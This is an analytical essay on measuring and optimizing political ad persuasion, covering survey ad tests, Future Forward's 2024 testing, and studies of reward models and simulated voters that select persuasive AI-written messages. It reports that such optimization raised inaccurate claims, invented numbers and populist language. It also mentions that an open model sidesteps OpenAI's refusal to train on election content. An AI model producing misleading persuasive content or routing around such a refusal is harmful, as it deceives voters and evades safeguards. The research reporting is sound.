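On average, the standard deviation of the ads' true effects was about half the mean effect, so it is common for an ad to be 50% more or less persuasive than average. The evidence is weaker for the 2020 races below the presidency, which are the most like Ellen Marsh's. For those races, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 0 to 0.85 points, so the ads may all have been about equally persuasive.

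Even if the ads do differ, a test of this size often picks the wrong one. In a close race, answers to a yes-or-no vote question have a standard deviation of 50 points. If adjusting for party, opinion of Trump and similar answers reduces this to 20, an ad that is truly half a point better than another would score higher only about 63% of the time with 348 people per ad, compared with about 55% without the adjustment.

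Hewitt and colleagues used simulations to find out whether testing is worth the money anyway. They assumed that $200 of ordinary television advertising wins one vote and that a new ad costs $15,000 to make. The simulated campaigns did best when they spent about 10% to 13% of their media budget on making and testing ads. For a campaign with $1 million, testing added 1,581 votes to the 5,000 it would have won without testing. For a campaign with $5 million, testing added 15,197 votes to the 25,000 it would have won otherwise. Testing gives rich campaigns a further advantage because they can afford to test more ads and then show the winner to more people.

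These gains depend on an assumption about how ads work outside a survey. The researchers expect the effects to be much smaller there, but assume that those of good and bad ads shrink in the same proportion. As far as they know, nobody has tested this. If the best ads in the survey lose a larger share of their effect than the others, the gains from testing are smaller.

The researchers also looked for features that make an ad persuasive. They took ideas from academic studies and campaign professionals, and had students rate each ad's tone, emotion, messenger, use of facts and other features. In 39 comparisons across the different kinds of race, only pushiness had a consistent and statistically significant association. Pushier ads improved opinions of the candidate more in both sets of 2020 races, but the pattern did not hold for vote choice. Features that predicted success in 2018 did not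 predict it in the 2020 races below the presidency.

A system that learned its style from the 2018 tests would therefore have had little useful guidance for 2020. However, the ratings were crude, and students often disagreed about how pushy an ad was. A more detailed description of the ads might predict their effects better.

Campaigns have increasingly paid for tests of their own ads. The company Swayable tested ads in 6 of the 30 closest House races in 2018 and in 20 of the 36 closest in 2022. Several of the paper's authors have a financial interest in Swayable, but the academic authors analyzed the data and were free to publish whatever they found.

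### Future Forward in 2024

Future Forward, a super PAC supporting Kamala Harris, used this method on a much larger scale. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on an election but may not coordinate directly with the candidate. The Atlantic's *Inside the Democratic Rupture That Undermined Kamala Harris’s Presidential Hopes* (2025) reports that the group collected more than 14 million voter surveys in the ten months before the election. It tested over 1,000 ads for Harris from dozens of firms, and the best performers ran heavily on swing-state television from August. According to The American Prospect, David Shor's consulting firm, Blue Rose Research, was in charge of choosing the most effective ads.

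If all 14 million surveys had been ad tests, each ad would have had up to 14,000 respondents, about 40 times as many as in Swayable's tests for the smaller 2020 races. Under the same assumptions as before, an ad that was 0.3 points better than another would have beaten it in a test about 90% of the time. Future Forward probably had enough data to rank ads by their immediate effect in a survey, but it is much less clear that this was the right measure to use.

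In March 2024, Future Forward told donors that its ads had a response rate "55% better than the average ad". This is plausible for a survey result, since an ad one standard deviation above the mean in the Swayable archive is about 51% better than average. But surveys used to select ads tend to overstate the effects of the ads that score highest, and a high score doesn't show that the ads won 55% more votes. After the election, the group told donors that its television ads had been about twice as persuasive as other Democratic television ads, most of which came from Harris's campaign.

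Based on its ad tests, Future Forward wanted Harris to talk about the economy. Early in 2024, when Joe Biden was still the candidate, it secretly tested 154 ads for him, and the one that performed worst portrayed Trump as a threat to democracy. In October, it warned that ads about Trump's unfitness for office were among its worst performers unless they explained how he would affect voters' lives. By then, Harris's campaign had begun to call Trump "unhinged, unstable, and unchecked", partly because his approval ratings were rising.

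Harris's campaign ran randomized tests too, but its senior advisers treated the results as one consideration among several. Future Forward relied more on its test results but didn't follow them mechanically. One of its strategists told The Atlantic that just picking the top ads from the spreadsheet would have produced "gobbledygook". The group did move away from ads made specifically for Latino and Asian American voters, because the ads that worked best for them in its tests were the same ones that worked best for everyone else.

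### What the tests leave out

Anat Shenker-Osorio, a Democratic messaging consultant, is one of the best-known critics of this approach. In *Bringing a Survey to a Gun Fight*, she argues that the tests measure what would work if a campaign had a captive audience. Survey respondents have to watch the ad, while real voters are scrolling, cooking or trying to avoid ads.

A survey that makes everyone watch an ad can rank ads in the wrong order. Suppose one ad raises support by 2 points among people who watch it, but only 20% of those who come across it keep watching. Another raises support by 1 point, and 50% keep watching. If people who skip an ad are unaffected, the first ad gains 0.4 points among everyone who comes across it, and the second gains 0.5. In the survey, the first ad looks twice as good. A campaign could reduce this problem by letting respondents skip the ad and counting everyone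 who had the chance to see it.

Shenker-Osorio also objects that respondents usually see a message once and without the other side's reply. Some messages work only after many repetitions, and others are easy to rebut. These criticisms of the usual test are fair, but a more expensive test can include repetition and an opposing ad. A campaign can also test possible replies to an attack. Harris's deputy campaign manager writes in The Bulwark's *Here’s What I Told the DNC Autopsy* that the campaign made five or six responses to Trump's ad about transgender rights and tested them against ads about the economy. The economic ads did better, so the campaign didn't answer the attack directly.

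It is harder to test whether supporters will repeat a message to their friends or bother to vote. Shenker-Osorio thinks both matter more than an ad's effect on a stranger's survey answer. A question about vote choice gives little information about either. An ad could win over a few undecided voters but bore some supporters into staying home, and its score would reflect only the first effect.

She uses experiments in her own work, and they also found that attacks on Trump's character did little, while statements about what he would do if elected seemed much more effective. Future Forward's tests may therefore have been accurate about the attacks it tried, but they didn't show that every attack on Trump would fail.

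Another complaint is that one group used its test to choose the content of so much of the party's advertising. Future Forward received more than 69% of the money given to Democratic presidential super PACs and granted over $220 million to 73 other organizations. If its surveys consistently overrated some kind of ad, that mistake would affect much of the party's spending. Groups with different methods would probably make different mistakes, although they might also work against each other, as Future Forward and Harris's campaign sometimes did.

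Axios' *Dem PACs gear up to battle each other for 2028* (2025) quotes the head of Priorities USA, a rival of the super PAC Future Forward, who says Democrats should stop relying on one super PAC for everyone's spending decisions. Priorities USA has an interest in this argument, because its fundraising fell from $258 million in 2020 to $56 million in the last election cycle. Future Forward also had conflicts of interest, because about 12% of its ads came from affiliates of a firm partly owned by two of the leaders who chose the ads. The group said such arrangements were not unusual in large campaigns.

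Future Forward's defenders say testing keeps donors from wasting money on ads that only political professionals like. A spokesperson told The Atlantic that data "can't solve every problem" but do show what voters really think. According to Axios, the group's supporters also say the ads had an effect in 2024, even if it wasn't large enough for Harris to win.

### Why one lost election settles neither case

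Jeff Hauser, who runs the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, argued in The American Prospect that if testing messages were the secret to winning, Future Forward should have been the most successful campaign operation in American history. Harris's loss is a reasonable answer to anyone who promised that testing would guarantee a win, but it doesn't show that testing made the ads worse.

Judging the method requires comparing Harris's result with the result she would have had if the ads had been chosen another way. Suppose she would have lost a state by 2 points without any ads from Future Forward. Ordinary ads might have cut the margin to 1.4 points, and well-tested ads to 1.1. She would have lost the state in every case, even though the well-tested ads gained 50% more than the ordinary ones. She would also have lost if the method had backfired and the tested ads had gained nothing.

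Harris's deputy campaign manager points out that the average shift towards Trump was significantly smaller in the states where the campaign competed than elsewhere. This is some evidence that campaigning helped. But those states also had more visits from the candidates, more volunteers and more of Trump's ads, so the difference may have had causes other than pro-Harris ads. The comparison also can't separate the effect of Future Forward's ads from that of the campaign's ads, because both ran in the same states.

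*Democrats screwed up so badly in 2024 election that even the autopsy* (Peoples, 2026) says the party's own report on the election faulted Harris for attacking Trump too little, though the full headline adds that the party's chair found the report substandard. Future Forward's tests, however, had suggested that purely negative ads were weak. Both could be right if attacks do little in a single viewing but gradually change what people think of a candidate. The election result doesn't show whether that happened.

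Critics of testing also read too much into single cases. Shenker-Osorio describes a 2008 campaign in California that left gay and lesbian couples out of its ads defending same-sex marriage because such images had tested badly. The campaign lost, but that doesn't show that the images would have helped. Way to Win, a progressive donor group that also criticizes the Democratic Party's reliance on quantitative research, says in *Towards Strength* that Democrats overrated Trump's ad about transgender rights, largely because of one widely publicized randomized test. Harris's deputy campaign manager agrees that it wasn't Trump's most effective ad. According to the campaign's data, the most effective was an earlier ad with clips of Harris saying that Biden's economic policies were working.

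A fairer test of the method would randomly assign media markets to top-scoring or average-scoring ads, then compare the official election results. A group that believed in its scores would be reluctant to do this, since half the markets would get what it considered worse ads. The difference would also probably be too small to detect in one election.

### Rated and actual persuasiveness

Some campaigns save money by skipping the control group and asking people how persuasive they find each ad. The evidence for this approach seemed good. In *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2007), Dillard, Weber and Vail combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude towards what it recommended. They concluded that such ratings are useful for planning campaigns.

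The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe disagrees. In a 2018 review of 151 pairs of messages, he found that the higher-rated message was actually more persuasive in only 58% of pairs, not significantly better than chance. He argues that the correlation of 0.41 is irrelevant to choosing between messages because it compares people rather than messages.

Suppose Marsh shows ad A, about the maternity ward, to one large group of voters and ad C, an attack ad, to another. In both groups, people who already like her rate the ad highly and say they will vote for her, while people who dislike her do neither. Ratings and support are then strongly correlated across people, whatever the ads contain. But C gets an average rating of 6.0 out of 10 and leaves support at 46%, while A gets 5.5 and leaves support at 48%. Despite the strong correlation, the ad with the higher average rating wins less support.

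Measuring people's attitudes or intentions after they see different messages works much better. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) compared effects within 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message. The relative effectiveness of messages was "strikingly similar" for attitudes, intentions and behavior. This supports using vote intention to rank ads, as long as the campaign compares people who saw different ads and doesn't ask them to judge the ads. But it is only indirect evidence about elections, because ballots are secret.

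### Who answers the survey

A message can also change the survey result without changing anyone's mind, by affecting who answers. Bailey, Hopkins and Rogers studied a canvassing effort that changed who responded to the follow-up survey.

Suppose Marsh's volunteers visit 1,000 voters, half of whom support her, and leave another 1,000 alone as a control group. The visits persuade nobody but irritate some of the incumbent's supporters. Later, a pollster contacts both groups:

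| | Control group | Visited group |
|---|---|---|
| Marsh's supporters who answer | 200 of 500 | 200 of 500 |
| Incumbent's supporters who answer | 200 of 500 | 180 of 500 |
| Support for Marsh among those who answer | 50.0% | 52.6% |

The survey shows an effect of 2.6 points, larger than that of the average ad in the Swayable archive, although the true effect is zero. A larger survey would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

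Dropout is less of a problem when people answer minutes after seeing an ad, because few of them leave in between. Hewitt and colleagues could check this for 22 of the 2020 tests. About 4% of people dropped out after they had been shown something. The ads significantly affected who finished in only one test, which is about what chance would produce. They also found no sign that Republicans, for example, were more likely to quit after seeing a Democratic ad.

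Even a 4% dropout rate could skew the results in the worst case. If 1,000 evenly divided people saw an ad and the 40 who left all opposed Marsh, her support among the rest would be 52.1%. The available data make such a lopsided loss unlikely in Swayable's 2020 tests, but a more offensive ad might drive away more opponents.

Some survey errors affect the ads' average result but not their ranking. In 2018, Swayable let people answer "no opinion" to some questions, and those who had seen the public service announcement chose it more often, probably because they knew less about the candidates. Leaving these people out could make every ad in a test look better or worse by about the same amount. Marsh could still choose the best ad, but she would be wrong about how many votes it would gain. An ad that drives unusually many opponents out of the survey is a bigger problem, because it can win the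 test for that reason alone.

### Whether the best ad stays the best

Most surveys taken soon after people see a message measure its effect at its peak. Kalla and Broockman's review of field experiments included only one published experiment on candidates' television ads. In that experiment, Gerber and colleagues (2011) found that the effects faded rapidly, but it was too small to compare different ads.

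The ranking of ads changes only if some ads' effects fade faster than others'. Evidence about fading is easy to confuse with evidence from repeated tests. A repeated test shows people the ad again, so it doesn't measure what remains of the first viewing's effect. Hewitt and colleagues reanalyzed experiments that tested policy ads twice, six months apart, and found that ads that did better the first time also tended to do better the second time. Hewitt and colleagues also cite a study by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, which found similar effects for seven ads at several points in an election. These results suggest that a test from last month is still useful, at least within one election.

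Researchers have to survey the same people again to find out whether some messages' effects last longer than others'. Hewitt and colleagues say there is fairly little evidence on this, in politics or elsewhere. They name one exception, a chapter in Coppock's book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2023).

A simple calculation shows how much variation in fading would be a problem. Suppose ads have an average immediate effect of 1 point with a standard deviation of 0.5, roughly the proportion in the Swayable archive. On average, they keep 40% of their effect until election day, roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues found a month after conversations with GPT-4o, and the strongest ads fade no faster than the rest. The correlation between an ad's immediate effect and its effect on election day then depends on how much the share they keep varies:

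| Standard deviation of the share that ads keep | Correlation between immediate and later effects |
|---|---|
| 0 percentage points | 1.00 |
| 10 percentage points | 0.87 |
| 20 percentage points | 0.67 |

Even in the last row, the immediate test is a useful guide, but it will often miss the best ad. If surprising or emotional ads have large effects that fade quickly, the correlation would be lower still. An optimizer that learned from immediate answers would then keep making ads of that kind.

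How quickly an ad's effect fades also affects when to run it. Future Forward preferred to spend close to election day, and its super PAC began running ads for the presidential race only after Harris had replaced Biden. Late spending makes sense if effects disappear within weeks. But in exit polls, 80% of voters said they had made up their minds before the end of August, when Future Forward's spending reached full force. If the effects of some ads last for months, those ads could have worked earlier, while more people were still deciding, but a survey taken right after people see an ad can't identify which ads those are.

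Marsh could find out by surveying the same people again later, but it would be expensive. Suppose one ad has a lasting effect of 1 point and another has a lasting effect of 0.6 points. With the same assumptions about noise as before, she would need about 39,000 people per ad in the second survey to detect the difference reliably. If half of the original respondents came back, she would have to recruit about 78,000 people per ad. At $2.50 per person, that would cost roughly $196,000 per ad, not including the second survey.

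This is more manageable for a group like Future Forward, which could test ten finalists this way with about 1.2 million interviews, less than a tenth of the number it collected in 2024.

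## Reward models and simulated voters

Swayable tested ads for the smaller 2020 races on 348 people each. Testing 10,000 drafts that way would cost about $8.7 million. To score that many, an operator has to replace the survey respondents with a reward model or with simulated voters, which are language models told to respond as particular people would. Either can score a draft in seconds for very little money.

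Reward models and simulated voters produce predictions that substitute for survey answers, which are already a substitute for votes. How much this matters depends on what the predictions are based on and whether anyone checks them against real people.

### A reward model trained on changes of opinion

AdLlama's reward model was trained on clicks. Hackenburg and colleagues trained theirs on 56,283 conversations, measuring persuasion as the change in each person's agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They cut each conversation into partial ones that ended after the first turn, the second turn, and so on, and trained a version of GPT-4o to predict from each partial conversation how persuasive the whole one would be. They also trained it to predict the person's next reply, whether that person would give the latest message a thumbs-up, and how they would rate the conversation, but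 only to keep the model from memorizing quirks of the training data.

In later experiments, the reward model chose each reply from 12 or 20 drafts. The researchers randomly assigned new participants to chatbots with or without the reward model, which tested its choices on real people.

With two open models, the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, the reward model added 2.32 percentage points to an average persuasive effect of 7.3. With commercial models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, it added 0.63 points to 9.8. The 0.63-point gain is an average of two experiments, one that found no gain and one that found a gain of 0.80.

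The researchers suggest that the commercial models' drafts were too similar to leave much to choose from. Under simple assumptions, the gain from choosing one reply is

gain ≈ r × s × m

Here s is the standard deviation of the drafts' true persuasive effects, r is the correlation between those effects and the reward model's scores, and m depends on the number of drafts, with a value of 1.63 for 12 drafts and 1.87 for 20. If r is 0.5 and s is 1 point, choosing the best-scoring of 12 drafts gains about 0.8 points. If s is only 0.3 points, the gain is about 0.24. Going from 12 drafts to 20 raises the gain by only 15%, assuming the scores stay equally reliable in a larger search.

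The reward model raised the smaller Llama's effect from roughly 6 points to 9, about the same as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that even people with little computing power could build a very persuasive system. A model of that size can run on a laptop, but the reward model that scored its drafts was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained through OpenAI's paid service. An operator who wanted to avoid OpenAI would need an open reward model that worked equally well, and the experiments didn't include one.

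Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 especially persuasive conversations gained only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant, possibly because one person's change of opinion is a noisy measure of a conversation's quality. Someone may move 20 points because of a strong argument, or because they misread the scale the first time. Imitation also copies conversations that scored well by chance, while a reward model can learn what many successful conversations have in common.

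A much simpler method produced a similar gain. Across the experiments, telling a chatbot to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its effect to 10.6 points, from 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. The reward model only chose among replies written under the same instructions, so an operator could use both methods. Giving the chatbots personal information about participants, such as their age, party and reasons for their opinion, added only 0.43 points on average. Better instructions would probably help Ellen Marsh more than a more detailed voter file.

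These experiments used models from early 2025 or before. They measured agreement with policies, so they don't show whether the reward model would have changed anyone's vote.

### Why accuracy fell

When the open models used the reward model, the share of their factual claims that were accurate fell by 2.22 percentage points. A version of GPT-4o with web search checked the claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Accuracy may have fallen because false claims persuade people better, or because the reward model favored replies with many claims. A chatbot that makes more claims may use weaker ones.

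The evidence favors the second explanation. The reward model increased the number of claims by about 1.15 per conversation, and conditions with more claims were generally more persuasive. After controlling for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that inaccurate claims made a conversation more persuasive.

They also told the larger Llama model to make up information. Compared with the ordinary instruction to use facts, this raised its share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 points, about as much as the reward model did. Its persuasive effect fell by 0.73 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.157). If inaccuracy had produced the reward model's gain, telling the model to make up information should also have raised its persuasive effect by more than 2 points. The 95% interval runs from about −1.7 to 0.3, so a gain that large is very unlikely.

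However, lies told on instruction may be clumsier than the errors a reward model happens to select. The experiment is also weak evidence about a campaign that lies much more often, because the instruction changed the model's accuracy only slightly.

If inaccuracy is a by-product, an operator could remove some of it without making the system much less persuasive. Training the open models to imitate persuasive conversations raised their accuracy by 4.89 points and left their persuasive effect about the same. But a reward model that predicts only opinion change gives the operator no reason to do this. The conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, instructions and training, averaged 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conversations.

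The reward model's gain may also fade. The follow-up found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, but it was part of the first experiment, before the reward model existed. If the reward model's extra 2.32 points faded at the same rate, between 0.8 and 1.0 points would be left. They could fade faster, because the reward model learned only from answers given right after each conversation, which didn't show which arguments people would remember.

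### Training on simulated voters

El and Zou used 20 voters simulated by GPT-4o mini for both training and testing. They trained Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, each with about 8 billion parameters, in two ways. The simpler method trained a model to imitate whichever of its two campaign statements the voters had preferred. The other, called text feedback, also trained it to predict the voters' comments, which could help it learn what made a statement win.

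The personas came from a collection of character descriptions that includes Dorothy from The Wizard of Oz, who lives in Kansas and loves her dog, and a bitter actor from the film Galaxy Quest. The instructions told the personas that two candidates were running, although both statements described the same person. The personas did not have to choose between parties and could not abstain.

Against its untrained version, Qwen won 52.4% of simulated votes after imitation and 53.0% after text feedback. Llama won 54.2% and 54.9%. GPT-4o then checked the models' output for harmful content:

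| What GPT-4o flagged | Before training | After imitation | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation in election statements, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Disinformation in election statements, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Populist language in election statements, Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| Populist language in election statements, Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
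| Disinformation in social media posts, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Disinformation in social media posts, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The paper's summary gives relative changes, which sound much larger than the absolute ones. Qwen's election disinformation rose by 22.3%, which is 1.27 percentage points, or about 13 more statements out of 1,024. Its social media disinformation rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's social media disinformation fell by 28.9% even though simulated users preferred the posts it wrote after training, so winning over a simulated audience doesn't always make a model less truthful.

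The summary also pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist language, but these figures come from different models. Llama made the 4.9% gain with text feedback. The increases in disinformation and populist language are Qwen's after imitation, which raised its vote share by 2.4 points.

Some of the changes could easily be due to chance. Qwen's election disinformation rose after imitation by only slightly more than its standard error, which is about 1.1 points with 1,024 statements before and after training. The increase in all four rows of election results is somewhat better evidence of a real effect, and Qwen's rise on social media is too large to plausibly be chance.

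The definition of disinformation is also narrow. GPT-4o flagged any number that was not in the source text, even if the number was correct. If Marsh's biography gave only the dates of her nursing career, saying she had been a nurse for 12 years would count as disinformation. A false claim that the incumbent wanted to close every hospital would not count, because it contains no number.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with personas described only by age, sex, education, income, and whether they lived in a city. Election disinformation then changed by an average of 0.0% in relative terms, while populist language still rose by 19.3%. The shift towards populism is therefore the more reliable finding, at least for audiences played by GPT-4o mini. The increase in invented numbers seems to depend on which personas the model plays.

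GPT-4o mini, which simulates the voters, and GPT-4o, the judge, are closely related, so they may miss the same problems. If both fail to detect that a claim is misleading, the simulated voters won't penalize it and the judge won't count it. The judge's disinformation labels matched human labels on 18 of 20 election statements, which gives some reassurance about the judge. But that check couldn't show whether real voters would have preferred the same statements. El and Zou point out that real people have knowledge from outside the text and may reject made-up claims.

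El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o mini to write campaign statements, but OpenAI's service rejected the job because it concerned elections. A campaign could avoid this restriction by using an open model, as they did for their main experiments. Like Hackenburg and colleagues, El and Zou did not measure real votes.

### Matching opinion and ranking messages

A simulated voter can be realistic in the sense that its answers resemble those of real people, but an optimizer needs it to predict how a message would change those answers. Suppose Marsh tests ad A, about the maternity ward, and ad C, the attack ad, with two simulators. Each number is the share of people who support her:

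| | Unrelated ad | Ad A | Ad C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real voters | 45% | 48% | 46% |
| Simulator 1 | 45% | 46% | 48% |
| Simulator 2 | 37% | 41% | 38% |

Marsh should use Simulator 2 to choose her ads because it identifies the right one, even though it is off by at least 7 points every time. A pollster would prefer Simulator 1, which is never off by more than 2 points, but it identifies the wrong ad.

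Many tests of simulated voters measure only the kind of accuracy a pollster needs. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes a comparison by the pollster G. Elliott Morris and the survey company Verasight, in which language models' estimates of Trump's approval and of voting intentions for Congress were wrong by 4 to 23 points. Verasight's follow-up, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, used GPT-5 and added people's real turnout history and their opinion of Trump's tariffs. Predictions of the midterm vote improved, but those of Trump's approval got worse. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in such results. The results also don't show whether the models could rank ads.

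The best evidence that models can predict treatment effects comes from a study led by Ashwini Ashokkumar. An early version from 2024, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between the effects GPT-4 predicted and the measured effects. Nature published the final version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, in 2026. It covers 70 US survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate the answers of a representative sample of Americans and compared those answers across experimental conditions. The predictions were about as accurate as the combined forecasts of many people. They also correlated strongly with results that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, which memorization can't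 explain.

GPT-4 consistently overestimated the effects, but this would not change which ads it chose if it exaggerated them all to the same degree. A bigger problem is that the experiments covered many different topics, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Suppose the true effects in those experiments have a standard deviation of 5 points and the predictions typically miss by 3. The correlation is then 0.86, and the model picks the larger of two effects 83% of the time. But the true effects of ads for the smaller 2020 races had a standard deviation of only about 0.5 points. With errors of the same size, the correlation falls to 0.16, and the model picks the better of two ads only 55% of the time. It would do better if its errors were similar for all of Marsh's ads, because they would cancel out when the ads were compared.

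Ashokkumar and colleagues also examined 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many ways of influencing people. Megastudies are closer to the task of choosing an ad, and the correlations were lower. They were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters, so a campaign that relies on its consultants' instincts might lose little by using a model instead.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether models that give realistic answers also estimate treatment effects accurately. They used an experiment that tested 11 messages and exercises about climate change on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three small language models, including the GPT-4o mini that El and Zou used to simulate voters, received the profiles of real participants and predicted their answers. The predictions were about as close to the real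 answers as those of ordinary statistical models. But the language models' estimates of treatment effects were wrong by about 9 points on average, twice as much as the statistical models'. Across countries, the correlation between the error in predicted answers and the error in estimated effects was only 0.10.

Li and Ji then chose instructions for the models the way a campaign might, by checking which ones best reproduced the answers of people who had seen no message. The winning method showed the models examples of answers from similar people. It made individual answers more realistic but the estimated effects less accurate in 8 of 9 comparisons. For one model's predictions of environmental action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another method, which asked the models to reason from a person's values to their behavior, improved 8 of the 9 estimates, but a check for realism would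 not have reliably selected it.

A model can misjudge the size of an effect and still rank messages correctly. The results on behavior are more worrying for a campaign that wants to raise turnout. When Li and Ji rewrote messages to argue for the opposite side, the predicted effects on opinions generally changed in the right direction, but the predicted effects on action showed no consistent pattern. The models also overstated how closely people's actions match their beliefs. The correlation between environmental action and belief in climate change was 0.11 among real participants, compared with 0.39 in GPT-4o mini's answers under the basic instructions. A simulated voter who likes Marsh's ad may therefore be much too likely to say they will turn out for her.

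Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with a large US survey and found the same excessive consistency among the simulated opinions. Real voters often hold opinions that don't fit together neatly, probably including some of the people a campaign most wants to persuade.

Simulations are also unreliable for predicting which message suits which group. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with a large US election survey and found that the models did poorly on subgroups and that small changes in the instructions could have serious effects. *The AI interviewer* describes a study in which GPT-4 repeated 154 psychology experiments and reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. An interaction occurs when the effect of one thing depends on another,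 as when an ad works better on younger voters than on older ones.

*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that simulated randomized tests are really observational studies, which compare people without assigning them to groups by chance. For example, telling a model that a voter has just watched an attack ad may lead it to simulate someone who follows politics closely. The difference between its answers with and without the ad would then partly reflect a difference between two simulated people. Giving both simulated voters the same detailed profile should reduce the problem, but no profile can specify everything.

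Most of this evidence comes from models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Better general models will probably help, but training on real responses may help more. In Jung and An's test on Upworthy headlines, a small model trained on clicks did better than Claude Opus 5.5. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments, which made the models' simulations of new experiments more accurate (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*). A campaign with a large archive of ad tests could try training a model on those tests.

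### How campaigns might use simulated voters

Companies already sell simulated opinion. The New Statesman (2026) describes Aaru, a billion-dollar start-up in New York that uses AI personas to predict election results and turnout, among other things. In March 2026, Axios cited an Aaru figure on trust in doctors and nurses without at first telling readers that it came from a simulation.

*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) offers political parties a guide to when they can use simulated focus groups. The guide considers the purpose of the research, the risk of acting on a wrong answer, and how closely the simulation is based on real data. Novelli said in an interview for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) that a party could use a simulated focus group for internal brainstorming, but shouldn't rely on it to decide whether to join an alliance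 or use it to learn how people make sense of politics. Novelli also warned that language models are good at imitating average behavior but poor at imitating unusual people, who can strongly influence others.

By these standards, El and Zou's film characters are based on very little real data. The other extreme is a "digital twin", a simulation of one real person based on extensive information about them. Digital twins are expensive and raise legal problems. Novelli prefers a simulated population whose characteristics match the electorate as a whole.

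The guide is sensible for single decisions, but it is harder to apply to a persuasion optimizer. Choosing between two drafts of an email is a small decision that Marsh can easily reverse. If an optimizer makes 10,000 such choices with the same simulator, one consistent mistake by the simulator can affect everything the campaign sends.

Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies how campaigns use technology, told Karpas in August that a couple of key Senate campaigns might experiment with simulated voters in the 2026 midterms. She expected simulated voters to be the next cutting-edge tool in the 2028 presidential race.

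A safer method is to add simulated answers to a real experiment instead of replacing it. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes several ways to do this. In a simple version, a model predicts the answers of all the real participants and many simulated ones. The researchers compare its predictions with the real answers to measure the error, then correct for it. This can reduce the number of real people needed by up to 25% if predictions and real answers have a correlation of 0.5, but by at most 9% if the correlation is 0.3. With a bad model, Marsh would need almost as many real people as before, but the model wouldn't lead her to the wrong ad.

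If she wants to use simulated voters alone, she should first check whether they can rank ads she has already tested. This is hard because her survey results are also noisy. With 348 people per ad and the same assumptions about noise as in the previous section, even a perfect simulator would have a correlation of only about 0.42 with the survey results. With 20 old ads, she could easily mistake a perfect simulator for a useless one. To reliably detect that a simulator has any skill, she would need about 42 ads if it were perfect and about 175 if its scores had a correlation of 0.5 with the ads' true effects. Testing 175 ads would cost her about $150,000, though a group like Future Forward already has enough tested ads.

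## Forecasting long-term effects from short-term signals

A proxy signal can be accurate when a campaign measures it but misleading about election day, because people adapt to what they are shown. Technology companies have studied this problem more than campaigns have. Most of their randomized tests last two weeks or less, but they want to know whether people will still be using their products a year later.

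### When early gains turn into losses

A bug in an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, once gave some users very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People who didn't find what they wanted searched again, and the ads looked more useful next to bad results. Microsoft's executives judged Bing by its share of all searches and its revenue, so the bug counted as an improvement on both measures.

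Kohavi and colleagues explain the result by splitting Bing's monthly queries into three parts:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a stretch of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose an average user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, or 20 queries in total. The bug raises queries per session to 2.2 and the monthly total to 22. If annoyed users later cut back to 8 sessions, the total falls to 17.6. The researchers recommend judging changes mainly by sessions per user, because satisfied people come back more often. They infer the bug's long-term loss, rather than measuring it, by comparing Bing to a shop that raises its prices, earns more for a while and then loses customers.

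Ellen Marsh could make the same mistake with a texting chatbot. If the chatbot answers vaguely, voters have to ask again, and the number of messages per conversation goes up.

Google measured how users changed over time. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, use the terms "ads blindness" and "ads sightedness" for changes in how likely people are to interact with the ads on a search page. If Google shows more ads, it earns more at first, but the average ad gets worse, and over time people look at and click on ads less. According to *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about the research, showing fewer ads earned less money in the short term but more in the long term. According to the research paper, *Focus on the Long-Term*, the change in users' behavior depended on the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked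 on. Google later halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages.

Facebook found a similar reversal when it sent some users fewer notifications. According to company data scientists quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), the change at first seemed to make users more satisfied but less active. Over the year-long test, however, their usage slowly recovered and ended up higher than among people who got the normal number of notifications. If the test had ended after a few weeks, the results would have favored sending more.

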